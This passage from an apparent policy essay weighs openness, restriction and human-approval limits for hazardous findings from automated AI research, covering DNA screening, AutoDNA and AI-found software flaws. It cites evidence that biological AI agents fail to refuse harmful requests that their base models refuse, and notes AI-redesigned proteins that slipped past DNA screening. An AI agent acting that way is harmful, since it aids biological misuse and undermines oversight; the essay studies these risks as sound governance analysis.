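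Regulators have tried to move from judging sequences by resemblance to judging them by function, but this is difficult in practice. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, reported on 2 October that a function-based standard would take effect eleven days later, although the promised guidance had not appeared. Better software will help, but if an automated system discovers that a sequence everyone thought harmless is dangerous, screeners will probably pass it until somebody tells them. Screening therefore can't fully replace decisions about findings, because someone has to notice the result, judge it credible and tell only the people who maintain the screening list.

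The limits on coverage are easier to fix. A Senate bill introduced in January 2026 would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require screening by gene-synthesis providers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, and the House has a related bill. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of DNA manufacturers asked Congress for a mandatory rule in an open letter described in FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Companies rarely request regulation, but the responsible DNA firms have a commercial interest in making their competitors bear the same costs.

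Screening could spread to other countries without a treaty. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that suppliers abroad may adopt it to keep access to the American market. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand have their own screening efforts, and the Australian campaigners want their government to block imports from suppliers that do not screen.

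Even advocates of these controls expect them to miss some orders. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, hope that by 2030 more than 80 percent of suppliers will screen both orders and customers, and that 90 percent will recognise sequences of concern in realistic tests. Because up to a fifth of suppliers might still not screen, Monrad and colleagues also want policies and disclosures to make it hard for a malicious buyer to tell which ones might let an order through. A list of those suppliers would then itself be an information hazard.

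### Findings that need only a computer

These controls suit biology because biological harm usually requires physical materials. A person who reads about a serious software flaw can exploit it from the same computer. Someone who understood a mathematical result that broke a widely used form of encryption would need only an ordinary computer to use it. Screening materials would not prevent either. *Agentic Economies* predicts that automated research will advance faster in fields where a computer can check the answer, so controls on materials may be unavailable in the fields where discoveries come fastest.

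Supporters can reply that structured access still applies. A developer that hosts an AI system for finding software flaws can vet users, refuse requests and close accounts. This is a good answer while only a few companies have the most capable systems, but it weakens once comparable models are free to download. Structured access also does nothing about a flaw that somebody has already published.

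Software makers can also repair their programs, a defence that biology mostly lacks. The 2025 weakness in DNA screening, for example, was usable with a computer alone, and the fixes went out before the paper was published. Repairs can prevent misuse of a software weakness roughly as refusing an order does for DNA, provided somebody maintains the program and its users install the update.

A more modest reply is that a control can be worth having even if it covers only the worst cases. In a survey of more than 100 national security experts reported by Bettelheim and Owens, 70 percent thought that AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years. The experts worried most about biology capable of causing a pandemic. Their fears are weak evidence of how likely the danger is, but a pandemic could kill millions of people before a vaccine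 was ready, so it makes sense to protect the materials first.

These controls don't help much with mathematics. A theorem has no supplier and no maintainer, and replacing an encryption standard across the world takes years. If an automated system found a way to break one, the system's owners would have to decide whom to tell and when.

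## The case for open and early disclosure

If an automated research system broke an encryption standard and its owners told nobody, banks and governments would go on relying on the standard, and anyone else who found the weakness could read their messages unnoticed. Advocates of openness expect secrecy to have this result quite often, because attackers are already looking for weaknesses, while many of the people who could guard against them don't know there is anything to look for. If that is right, withholding a finding harms defenders more than attackers.

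A private warning helps, but it reaches only the defenders the discoverer thinks to contact. For a biological finding, these might include vaccine developers, hospital laboratories and DNA suppliers in dozens of countries, and the discoverer may not know about the group with the best idea for a defence. Automated research makes this gap more worrying, because a rival with a similar system could reach the same result even if it is never published.

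Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, worked out when this argument holds. The paper responded to a dispute that began in February 2019, when OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce fake news. Researchers who released similar models replied that malicious users could easily build their own and that defenders needed to study the technology. Two master's students at Brown University published a copy of GPT-2 to show that holding it back was futile. Shevlane and Dafoe noticed that most of these arguments came from software security and asked whether they held in other fields.

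### What publication gives to each side

A publication can help some people misuse knowledge and help others protect against that misuse, so its overall effect depends on which is larger. To judge how much a publication helps attackers, Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway, by finding it themselves or hearing it from one another. They also ask whether attackers could use it, since a paper may be hard to follow or may cover only a small part of what an attack requires.

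Publication matters most to people in the so-called "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply a finding but not to make it. A well-funded state laboratory may not need the paper, and most members of the public couldn't use it. Who falls in the zone depends on what is released. A scientific insight alone mainly helps skilled groups that had nearly found it themselves, while ready-made code also helps people with very little skill.

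The same questions apply to defenders, who may already know about the danger or be unable to act on a warning. Defenders also need a solution, so publication helps them more if it leads many people to look for one, if an effective one exists, and if it can spread easily. A weakness in door locks, for example, is harder to fix than one in a company's own website, because each lock has to be fixed separately.

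Shevlane and Dafoe reject the popular argument for publishing that another research group will soon publish the same thing. Every group could say this about the others. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that researchers instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This seems right for automated research too, where several companies may run similar systems and each could use its competitors to justify publishing. The possibility that attackers will make the discovery themselves still counts in favour of publishing.

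### A software flaw and a biological finding

Suppose an automated system finds a flaw in a popular web browser. Other people may well find it too, because software has a steady supply of flaws and finding one is usually easier than making a scientific discovery. The browser's maintainers can often write a patch within weeks. The patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to most users. Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that publishing software flaws often helps defenders, at least once the maintainers have had time to prepare.

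AI developers have adopted a version of this practice. According to OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), the company's systems had already found previously unknown flaws in other people's software. OpenAI reports these flaws privately first and by default sets no date for publishing them, because it expects its models to find more flaws, and more complex ones, which may take longer to fix. Shevlane and Dafoe's estimate of a few weeks dates from 2020, when people still found most flaws. If machines find flaws faster than maintainers can fix them, early publication becomes less attractive even in software, although waiting also gives attackers longer to find the same flaws.

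If the system finds a change that makes a virus spread more easily between people, fewer attackers could have discovered it themselves, so publication reveals more to them. They would still need materials and laboratory skill, which makes the paper less immediately useful than working attack code. The larger difference is for defenders, who have to develop a vaccine, test it, manufacture it and get it to people, and may fail at the first step. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of HIV, which still had no vaccine when they wrote. The case for publishing would be much stronger if an effective treatment could be ready reasonably soon.

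A reviewer would do better to ask who can fix a particular problem, and how quickly, than whether it belongs to biology or software. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, and there is some support for their criticism in Shevlane and Dafoe's factors, because the only complete remedy was to replace the lock system. The AI-redesigned proteins that got past DNA screening were a biological finding, but the remedy was software that only a fairly small number of companies had to install.

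Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases, because AI often exploits social habits that nobody can patch, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone. But they deliberately leave out the benefits of publication other than security, including economic growth and outside scrutiny of laboratories, so a finding that slightly favours attackers could still be worth publishing.

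### What restriction costs

Other scientists cannot check a withheld result. Later analysis could correct the autonomous materials laboratory's claims about new compounds because the laboratory had published them. If a system wrongly reports that a harmless change makes a virus dangerous, and a panel keeps the report secret, the error could restrict useful work for years.

Restriction can also weaken the search for countermeasures. Nick Sofroniew of EvolutionaryScale told the National Academies workshop that leaving viral data out of the company's ESM3 model had made it less valuable to researchers who study viruses and develop vaccines. Some participants worried that National Academies proposals for formal risk scores could also deter work on countermeasures, since scientists often have to study a threat to design a defence against it.

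Restriction also gives power to whoever decides what to withhold. James Diggans of the DNA supplier Twist Bioscience told the National Academies that the people who reviewed the study of redesigned proteins before publication had widely varying opinions, which followed their personal tolerance for risk. The most cautious reviewers could have an outsized influence, he said, because information was removed until everyone was satisfied. A panel that works this way effectively gives each member a veto, whatever its written rules.

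Outsiders may also be unable to tell whether the panel is doing its job. *High Risk Research* (2026), from the US Congress's audit office, GAO, found that the health department does not always publish key information about its reviews of pathogen research. GAO recommended that it publish more, and the department neither agreed nor disagreed. Controlling access also raises a problem of fairness. Even the scientists who proposed limits on pathogen data in *Science* in February 2026 warned that governments must not shut out researchers from less wealthy institutions or countries (quoted in Newsmax's *Scientists*, 2026).

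### Objections to the July 2026 policy

American infectious-disease researchers made several of these complaints about the policy of July 2026. That policy mainly restricts funding rather than publication, but the reasoning carries over because blocking research also deprives defenders of knowledge they could use. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) said that the definitions were broad, the penalties high and the line between DGOF and "potential" DGOF ambiguous. It predicted that the bans would weaken the country's ability to respond to outbreaks. Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the government should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful work.

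Gigi Gronvall thought the new U.S. policy on risky pathogen research was meant to "put a chill" on all kinds of infectious-disease research (Reardon, 2026, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter controls, said the policy could turn out anywhere from too permissive to too restrictive. The infection-prevention consultant Brenna Doran asked what gap the new oversight board would fill and who would choose its members (*Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?*, Infection Control Today, 2026).

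The rules bar a broad range of outcomes. The list in *Stopping High Risk Life Sciences Research Policy* (2026), as published by ASPR, the federal preparedness agency, includes disrupting the effectiveness of an immunisation and making an agent resistant to useful treatments. A scientist asking which mutations might defeat a vaccine would have to judge whether the work could also seriously harm society. *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research and Restricts Certain International Projects* (Baer, 2026) reports that a mistake can lead to up to five years without federal funding, so a cautious scientist might choose another subject.

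There is some evidence of this wider effect. Forty projects that the government suspended in 2025 are still on hold, and about half concern tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Critics object that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, and that some of the halted antibody work had no direct connection with pathogens.

The U.S. Government replies that it does not intend to impede researchers' ability to conduct or publish basic and applied research. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that NIH director Jay Bhattacharya defended the policy by saying that some categories of research are too risky to pursue.

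Whether the ban will leave the country with fewer vaccines is harder to establish. The microbiologist Arturo Casadevall, interviewed for Undark's *Should We Make Viruses More Dangerous* (2025), argues that such experiments can give clear answers that no other source provides. For the magazine Persuasion, Lipsitch, a critic, summarised the defenders' best case as the hope that what scientists can do in the laboratory will show them what nature is going to do. Wain-Hobson, in *Headwinds and harm*, asks for a single example in which dangerous, rather than ordinary, gain-of-function research helped to develop a diagnostic, drug or vaccine. He strongly supports research on natural viruses, however. When Andes hantavirus broke out on a cruise ship, he says, scientists could reassure the public because they already knew that it doesn't spread easily between people.

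GAO's position was between them. It found that the research had advanced knowledge of how pathogens infect people and spread. It also found broad agreement that the research carries risks, but not on how far it had led directly to vaccines or treatments. GAO relied on 11 articles and similar works, seven of them commentaries, along with some policy reports and interviews with eight experts, so its findings are better evidence of expert opinion than of what the research produced. The claim of lost countermeasures therefore looks weak for the most dangerous experiments, but much more convincing for the tuberculosis and antibody projects that vague rules also covered.

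### Whether an untested design is a hazard

Some sceptics think much of the output of automated biology needs no restriction because it isn't dangerous yet. The Congressional Research Service points out that AI-generated designs may not be viable and may present no biosecurity risk. A program can produce thousands of designs in an afternoon, and many would do nothing if made. On this view, keeping them secret would have all the drawbacks of restriction but would only protect the public from untested designs. The US exemption for most purely computational work partly fits this reasoning.

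The usual reply is that a ranked list of guesses can still save an attacker a great deal of work. In an invented example, one possible design in 10,000 works and a laboratory can test 100. If it picks at random, it has about a 1 percent chance of finding one that works. If it tests a model's top 100 candidates and five of them work, it will find all five, even though the sceptic would be right that 95 percent of the list was useless.

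How much a real list would help depends on how good its ranking is, which is hard to test safely. Diggans told the National Academies workshop that researchers can't make the redesigned proteins just to see whether they would be excellent weapons. Another participant replied that some cases don't need a test, and that researchers should stop if a model gives a design a 50 percent chance of being worse than any existing virus. Héctor García Martín of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory noted that avoiding such tests also makes the models' predictions less reliable, and suggested running some risky experiments under strict controls in government facilities.

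The sceptical argument, that untested designs are of little use to attackers, holds for raw, unranked output but is poor for a short list from a model with a record of accurate predictions. Automated laboratories weaken it further by making testing cheaper for anyone who can get access to one. The argument is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the case for openness. Screening companies changed their software in response to protein designs that existed only on computers. If defenders can learn enough from untested designs to act, attackers may also learn something useful from them.

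### Hazards with no defence

Openness is hardest to defend when no protection against misuse exists. Shevlane and Dafoe consider whether scientists in the 1960s should have published research on enriching uranium. If countries such as India and Pakistan had both received it, each would have been better able to destroy the other's cities, and neither would have been safer, because the design of a centrifuge does not help anyone build a better bunker. Publishing a method for making a virus that no vaccine could stop would similarly help only attackers.

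The virologist Michael Imperiale, who served on the federal panel that reviewed the H5N1 bird flu papers, told the National Academies workshop that openness should perhaps no longer be the default. He argued that the balance of risks and benefits has changed because dangerous biology is cheaper and accessible to many more people than it was decades ago.

Many advocates of openness allow for exceptions. Anthony Gitter of the University of Wisconsin–Madison told the National Academies that science should be open by default unless there is a very specific need for controlled access. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict a finding. The rule is sensible for the great majority of results, but it doesn't help much with the rare result that meets the exception, because someone still has to recognise it and decide who may see it.

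It is better to publish the warning and withhold the method. Shevlane and Dafoe acknowledge that civilians could use basic facts about nuclear weapons, such as the size of the explosion and the danger of fallout, without learning how to build one. Richard Sever of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory Press similarly suggested at the National Academies workshop that researchers could release part of a finding and decide in steps how much more to reveal.

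Mirror life shows how a warning can help even without a medical defence. Mirror organisms would be microbes engineered from mirror images of the molecules that natural life uses, and in theory they could threaten all life on Earth. Scientists described the danger openly in *Science*, and the July 2026 policy now bars federal funding for creating them. Wain-Hobson, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, calls the ban excellent and in line with what many of the article's signatories were thinking. The defenders here were the funders, who could refuse to pay for the work. Huxiu reports that scientists disagree about a ban. Malicious readers can also use any public warning to learn what to aim for.

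The scientists who warned about mirror life did so while the organisms were still hypothetical, so they had no finished method to withhold. The owners of an automated system may not have that advantage, because the system could produce the warning and the method in the same run unless someone stopped it first.

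## The case for limiting what research systems may do without human approval

A single run of an automated system may produce both the first sign of danger and a working method. In that case, review panels, editors and DNA suppliers can act only after the method exists. Supporters of limits therefore want to decide in advance which steps a system may take without human approval, so that the worst findings are never produced.

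The argument for limiting research gets stronger as the number of findings grows, because the later checkpoints have to work every time. Suppose a laboratory has a 99 percent chance of keeping any one hazardous finding secret. If automated research produces 100 such findings and the leaks are independent, the chance that all of them stay secret is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. Limits on the research can fail too, but then the panel, the editor and the supplier still have a chance to act.

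### The vulnerable world hypothesis

This position derives from a general argument about technology. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. No one has drawn a black ball so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and an invention cannot be undone once it is made.

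He illustrates this with nuclear weapons, which need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to make. Suppose that glass, metal and a battery had been enough. All three of the other positions would then have failed. Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, would have had to explain the danger to persuade his colleagues to stop publishing, and explaining it would have spread the secret. Other physicists would have worked it out eventually. Governments could not have controlled such common materials, and publication would have helped attackers without giving anyone a defence.

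Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, there is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and human motives vary so much that a few people would cause mass destruction even if they suffered greatly for it. Devastation means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall in global GDP of more than half lasting over a decade.

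Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The virologist Angela Rasmussen (2026), in *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn’t Throw Bioweapons*, calls biosecurity scenarios speculative fiction, usually offered by people without evidence, and points out that virologists already work under institutional, local, federal and sometimes international rules. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* takes the danger seriously but acknowledges that there is no public evidence of an AI agent independently starting a biological weapons project. The case for limits therefore depends on how large the loss could be, and the thought experiment gives a regulator no way to estimate how likely that loss is.

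Bostrom's general remedy is far more drastic than a rule for laboratories. He thinks protection against every kind of black ball would require intensive preventive policing and strong global governance. He considers a halt to all technological development unrealistic and disastrous, but thinks it can make sense to give up particularly dangerous lines of research. His example is work on cheaper ways to enrich uranium, since slightly cheaper nuclear energy would hardly make up for easier access to bombs.

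### Excluded topics

A rule on excluded topics would apply this advice to automated systems by requiring them to refuse certain lines of research, whatever the user asked for. The seven outcomes in the US policy on dangerous gain-of-function research could serve as a first draft of the list. A laboratory could write the list in an afternoon, and an inspector could check the system's work against it.

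It is hard to know what to put on a list of research that needs human approval. Bostrom compares discovery to drawing balls from an urn, with colour standing for how harmful each one is. The comparison is no help if the colour is a complete surprise, so he supposes that the balls also differ in texture, which gives a clue to their colour. Someone who sets out to make a virus spread more easily has a very clear clue. The mousepox researchers, who were working on pest control, had much less to go on. *Prioritizing Safeguarding Over Autonomy* (Tang, Jin and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the risks of AI scientists, has a separate category for cases in which an agent with a harmless task takes a dangerous step or makes a hazardous by-product along the way. A list of topics would catch few of these cases.

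Excluding topics could also block defensive work, such as research on how viruses escape vaccines. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) argues more broadly that AI's potential to expand the solutions to biological threats deserves at least as much attention as the threats. The rule could make people less safe if it slowed defenders while attackers ignored it.

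The best reply is to exclude the topic only from autonomous work. A vaccine group could still use AI to read papers and analyse outbreak data, and its scientists could run sensitive experiments themselves under the usual review. The list could also exempt mainly protective technologies, such as disease monitoring, which Bostrom wants society to speed up while it slows dangerous ones. These changes would hinder defenders much less than a full exclusion, though a group that needs thousands of sensitive experiments would still lose most of the benefit of automation.

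### Giving information and carrying out experiments

Because a list of topics misses so much, other proposals focus on what the system does. *AI Scientist Agents and Biosecurity*, a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), separates "informational assistance" from "executable scientific agency". A chatbot that explains a technique leaves the reader to carry out the experiment, while an agent connected to laboratory robots can do it itself.

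The position paper criticizes debates about biosecurity for often failing to distinguish the two. Today's agents are increasingly good at long plans and at directing structured, robot-run work, but they still struggle with hands-on skill, ambiguous physical results and open-ended troubleshooting. A lone amateur without a laboratory therefore gains fairly little from them, while a well-funded group with automated equipment could gain a lot. The paper's main near-term concerns are such groups and some forms of attack on agriculture. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) similarly argues that the risk depends on the user's expertise, intent and access to tools and materials as well as on the AI. It calls for responsibilities to increase as systems pass capability thresholds.

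If the danger increases when an experiment is carried out, it is sensible to require a person's approval before that step. The ICML paper does not include this among its main recommendations, which are better synthesis screening, better disease surveillance and more investment in AI-assisted defence. The distinction between planning and execution is less useful for in silico research, where running the program is the experiment.

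### AutoDNA

AutoDNA, a system from a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, shows how much of an experiment AI agents can now carry out. It appeared in *Nature* on 4 November 2026, according to 中村 (2026), in *AIは、実験室でどこまで働けるか*. An earlier preprint by Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering*, explains how it works.

A user types a request in ordinary language. One agent drafts a procedure, another searches the scientific literature, and a third checks which reagents are in stock. A fourth suggests improvements if the results disappoint. A fifth turns the procedure into instrument code, and a sixth schedules and runs the code, checks the results and reports back to the planner. The cycle repeats until the results meet the user's goal. Several users can share the machines, and Wu and colleagues intend the service for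 non-experts.

In one test, the agents improved a method of making DNA with enzymes. Over several rounds, they raised the average yield per step from 93 percent to about 98 percent, close to the best result human scientists had reached. The test strand was only eight letters long. Wu and colleagues emphasise that nobody gave the agents a fixed set of variables to try, so the agents could find options that human experts overlook. This freedom is useful for improving chemistry, but it makes the work harder to judge from a plan.

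In the largest demonstration, AutoDNA encoded digital data as DNA, made and stored the DNA, read it back and recovered the data without error. 中村 reports 11,382 instrument operations in total, on more than 20 kinds of machine. The 2025 preprint had reported more than 9,300 steps for the same application.

Wu and colleagues describe the workflow as running "without human intervention", but Turner (2026) reports in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* that people built and configured the laboratory, prepared reagents, restocked supplies, dealt with a few equipment failures and interpreted some results. None of these jobs involved deciding whether an experiment should go ahead. Turner also notes that the demonstrations involved no cells or animals, and that the *Nature* paper does not establish that a novice could do dangerous biology with the system.

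AutoDNA checks its instrument code in a simulation before running it, which Turner says might catch a mistake such as taking a measurement before the sample is in the machine. During one of the preprint's tests, an agent found a missing step that would have left the instruments heating and measuring empty wells. But a dangerous experiment with correct code would pass this check. James Zou, in a commentary published with the *Nature* paper and quoted by Turner, writes that "operational safety is not the same as biosecurity" and calls for screening proposed experiments before anyone runs them. A more ambitious simulation would not fully solve the problem either. King points out that simulation can reject impossible protocols but cannot reveal phenomena missing from the model, and a hazardous result that nobody was looking for may well be one of those.

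The synthetic biologist Julius Lucks objected to the lack of oversight. "You set up this operation, and then you're not in the loop," he told *Nature*. Haibo Chen, one of AutoDNA's creators, answered that the laboratory would need a dedicated biosafety and biosecurity plan, with explicit human authorisation and the ability to monitor and pause experiments. His answer suggests that at least some of these safeguards were not yet in place.

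### Human authorisation before high-risk experiments

Under the authorisation proposal, the system could run low-risk experiments without approval, but a named person would have to approve any experiment in a high-risk class before the system ran it.

Bostrom's history of nuclear testing includes an example of a pause to check a risk. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the Los Alamos laboratory, told his superior and ordered further calculations, which indicated that it would not. The first test, in 1945, confirmed this. But in 1954 a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo released 15 megatons of energy instead of the expected 6 or so, because American scientists had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute. Fallout poisoned islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.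 Careful people had approved both tests, so requiring approval protects the public only as far as the approvers understand the experiment.

High volume makes careful approval harder. The early robot scientist Adam could already start about 1,000 new experiments a day, according to *Representation of research hypotheses*. A reviewer who spent one minute on each would need almost 17 hours to review a day's experiments, and would probably soon approve everything. Some scientists don't want people involved at this level. One, quoted in the biotechnology magazine GEN, draws a comparison with self-driving cars and wants people to set the destinations but not always drive.

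Supporters can accept most of this and ask for approval of classes of experiment. The Ginkgo project might have needed one approval, plus another whenever GPT-5 proposed an unfamiliar kind of ingredient. A system would need further approval only to use a new organism, for example, or if a result crossed a warning threshold. Requests would then be rare enough for people to read properly. The drawback is that software has to recognise when an experiment falls outside its approved class. Turner wants evaluators to test this on the complete system by checking whether it detects and correctly classifies prohibited experiments before they run.

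Someone also has to decide whose approval counts. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues warn that accountability becomes diffuse when agents act across institutions, as when an agent at one university sends work to robots at another. It seems better for the university with the robots to give approval, because its staff can physically stop the experiment.

Requiring human approval could help prevent accidents as well as misuse. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* predicts that AI will lead more people to attempt ambitious biology, including hobbyists and poorly resourced laboratories with no harmful intent. An approver could ask whether such a group has the facilities to contain its experiment, but these groups are the least likely to have a qualified approver.

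### Limits on purchasing and synthesis

An agent that needs approval for an experiment might still be able to buy the materials. *Agentic Economies* describes a possible scientific economy in which AI agents negotiate, trade and allocate resources alongside people. A purchasing limit would let an agent prepare an order but require a person to place it, at least for sensitive materials. The delay should be small, because laboratories buy ingredients much less often than they test them. Ginkgo's staff also already decided which of GPT-5's suggestions to buy. This check would complement supplier screening, because a scientist in the laboratory can find out what the material is for.

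Purchasing limits are weaker when a laboratory makes its own materials. AutoDNA can synthesise DNA on site, so an outside supplier may never see an order. In a similar laboratory, the limit would need to apply to the synthesis equipment itself, and a person would have to approve any job outside an agreed class. Bostrom suggests a stricter system, in which a few closely monitored companies provide DNA synthesis as a service and ordinary users can't buy the machines. That would be easier to supervise, but it would take equipment away from many honest laboratories.

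### Systems that stop and report

The remaining proposal is to train the research system to detect danger itself. Homeland Security Newswire argues that an agent should be able to "recognize, resist, and report a dangerous path", even when it arises from a permissible goal. In the pest-control example, the system would stop after the first alarming batch and alert a named person. The proposal is attractive because the software can examine every result as it arrives, including results that no reviewer has time to read.

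There is limited reason to trust current systems to stop themselves. Tang and colleagues warned in 2024 that agents often had a poor grasp of the risks in their long-term plans, and that an agent designing a compound might fail to assess its toxicity. Models have improved greatly since then, but *BioVeil MATRIX* (2026) presents evidence that biological agents can systematically fail to refuse harmful requests even when their underlying models, used alone, refuse comparable ones. Noticing a hazard that nobody mentioned is probably harder than refusing an openly harmful request. Tang and colleagues propose combining better-trained agents with licences for users, audits of usage logs and oversight of the tools that agents operate. Self-stopping seems worth having as one layer among several, provided that laboratories don't use it as a reason to drop human approval.

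### Laboratories that ignore the limits

None of these limits binds a laboratory that refuses to adopt them. AutoDNA was built in Shanghai, where conditions on American grants don't apply, and a company may fear losing business to competitors that don't wait for approval. Bostrom's own analysis supports this objection, since he says that one actor's extra caution would do basically nothing about a technology that lets almost anyone cause mass destruction.

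Supporters reply that delay can still be valuable. Bostrom argues that even if people will eventually develop every possible technology, the order in which they do so matters, and a vaccine or detection system that arrives before the threat could save many lives. How much delay one laboratory can achieve depends on how close its rivals are.

Competition may also be less of an obstacle to these limits when dangerous results are unintended than when they are deliberate. Companies compete to make cheaper proteins and better drugs, and failing to discover a dangerous virus doesn't hurt their sales. If approval is needed only at a few high-risk steps, a company can adopt the rule without falling far behind. This argument doesn't apply to a government or armed group that wants the dangerous result, since it would have no reason to limit its own system.

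## Whether reviewers, human or automated, can keep up with the volume

Under all four positions, somebody has to read results and notice the dangerous ones. Whether people can do this depends on how many results look worrying enough to need a careful reading. Nobody has counted such results for automated research, but there is a rough count for ordinary biology and a much better one for software.

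### A queue built from bioRxiv

*The Biosecurity Blind Spot* (Sharma, Singh and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of dual-use research on the biology preprint server bioRxiv. The study collected the titles and abstracts of 52,713 preprints from 2024 and 2025. A keyword filter kept the 2,361 that contained terms from US policy or from the control lists of the Australia Group, a group of countries that coordinates export controls. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, then scored the 1,000 most recent of these from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria, including whether the work made a pathogen more harmful and whether the abstract gave away production details. It scored each paper three times, with the criteria in a different order each time. Of the 1,000 papers, 232 were flagged because they averaged 3 or more on at least one criterion.

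The 232 flagged papers are better understood as ones that a cautious reader would want to look at again, and Sharma and colleagues don't claim that they are dangerous. Their method later flagged a paper on how a bat coronavirus might spread to other species, which they consider legitimate public-health research. The method scores only titles and abstracts, and no large group of experts has checked the scores.

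Even so, the figures allow a rough estimate of the workload. If GPT-4.1 had flagged the same share of all 2,361 papers, it would have flagged about 548 over the two years, or 274 a year. The new US review body has a target of 90 days for a proposal. If a panel took that long over each paper, the number under review at any time would be

274 × 90/365 ≈ 68.

With ten times as many papers, it would be about 680.

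This calculation assumes that the older papers resemble the newest thousand, that papers arrive evenly through the year, that each review takes exactly 90 days, and that the keyword filter misses nothing. The most important assumption is that the number of reviewers grows along with the number of papers. If 2,740 papers arrived in a year and the panel could still finish only 274, the backlog would grow by 2,466. A paper that arrived at the end of that year would wait about nine years for review.

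The staffing needed is fairly modest. If three experts each spent a day on every paper, 274 papers would take 822 working days, or about four people working full time for a year. Ten times as many papers would need about 37 people. A government could afford that, although it might have trouble finding 37 people with the right experience.

The size of the review queue also depends heavily on the threshold for review. GPT-4.1 flagged only 13 of the 1,000 papers under all three of the study's categories (dual-use research, pandemic pathogens and excessive technical detail). A panel that reviewed only papers of that kind would receive about 15 a year and have four open at once, compared with 68 from the same literature under a looser threshold.

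A tenfold rise in biology papers would strain reviewers, but they might still keep up. Their workload could grow far more than tenfold if they had to review individual results from automated research, since a single project may run thousands of experiments before anyone writes a paper.

### AI-found software flaws

Software security is the closest thing to a real test, because AI systems already find flaws there faster than people can check them. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, in which it and about 50 partners use its model Claude Mythos Preview to search important software for weaknesses. Anthropic also scans open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Six outside security firms check a share of what the model finds. They reproduce each flaw, decide whether it is real, rate its severity and write a report for the maintainers, who get time to fix it before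 the details become public. This process is quite close to the results-stage review that some people want for biology.

*Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) reproduces the totals that Anthropic posted on 22 May. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from the same day, gives the number of candidate flaws, and Anthropic (2026) gives the totals for 2 November.

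| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Reported flaws known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Reported flaws with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between those dates, Anthropic sent maintainers about 21 reports a day, and maintainers patched about three flaws a day. At that rate of patching, they would need almost four years to fix the flaws already reported, even if Anthropic sent them nothing new. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

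In May Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Most maintainers were still within the 90 days it normally allows before publishing a flaw, it had probably missed some patches released without public notice, and maintainers were overloaded. The first reason has since weakened. Even if all 629 known patches had fixed flaws from the May group, more than 900 of that group would still have no known patch over five months later, although Anthropic has withdrawn some reports as duplicates. Anthropic also said that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but that figure presumably covers only patched flaws, so it is a poor guide to how long the others will take.

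The checking is also slow. Anthropic calls human review the "rate limiting step", and the outside firms had examined 6,376 of the 37,966 candidates by November. Anthropic sent most reports (3,225 of 5,087) directly to maintainers without this check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for unchecked findings. A biosecurity panel that fell behind would have more trouble passing the checking on to others, because a maintainer can usually test a doubtful report by running the program, while a vaccine developer could not safely test an unchecked report about a virus.

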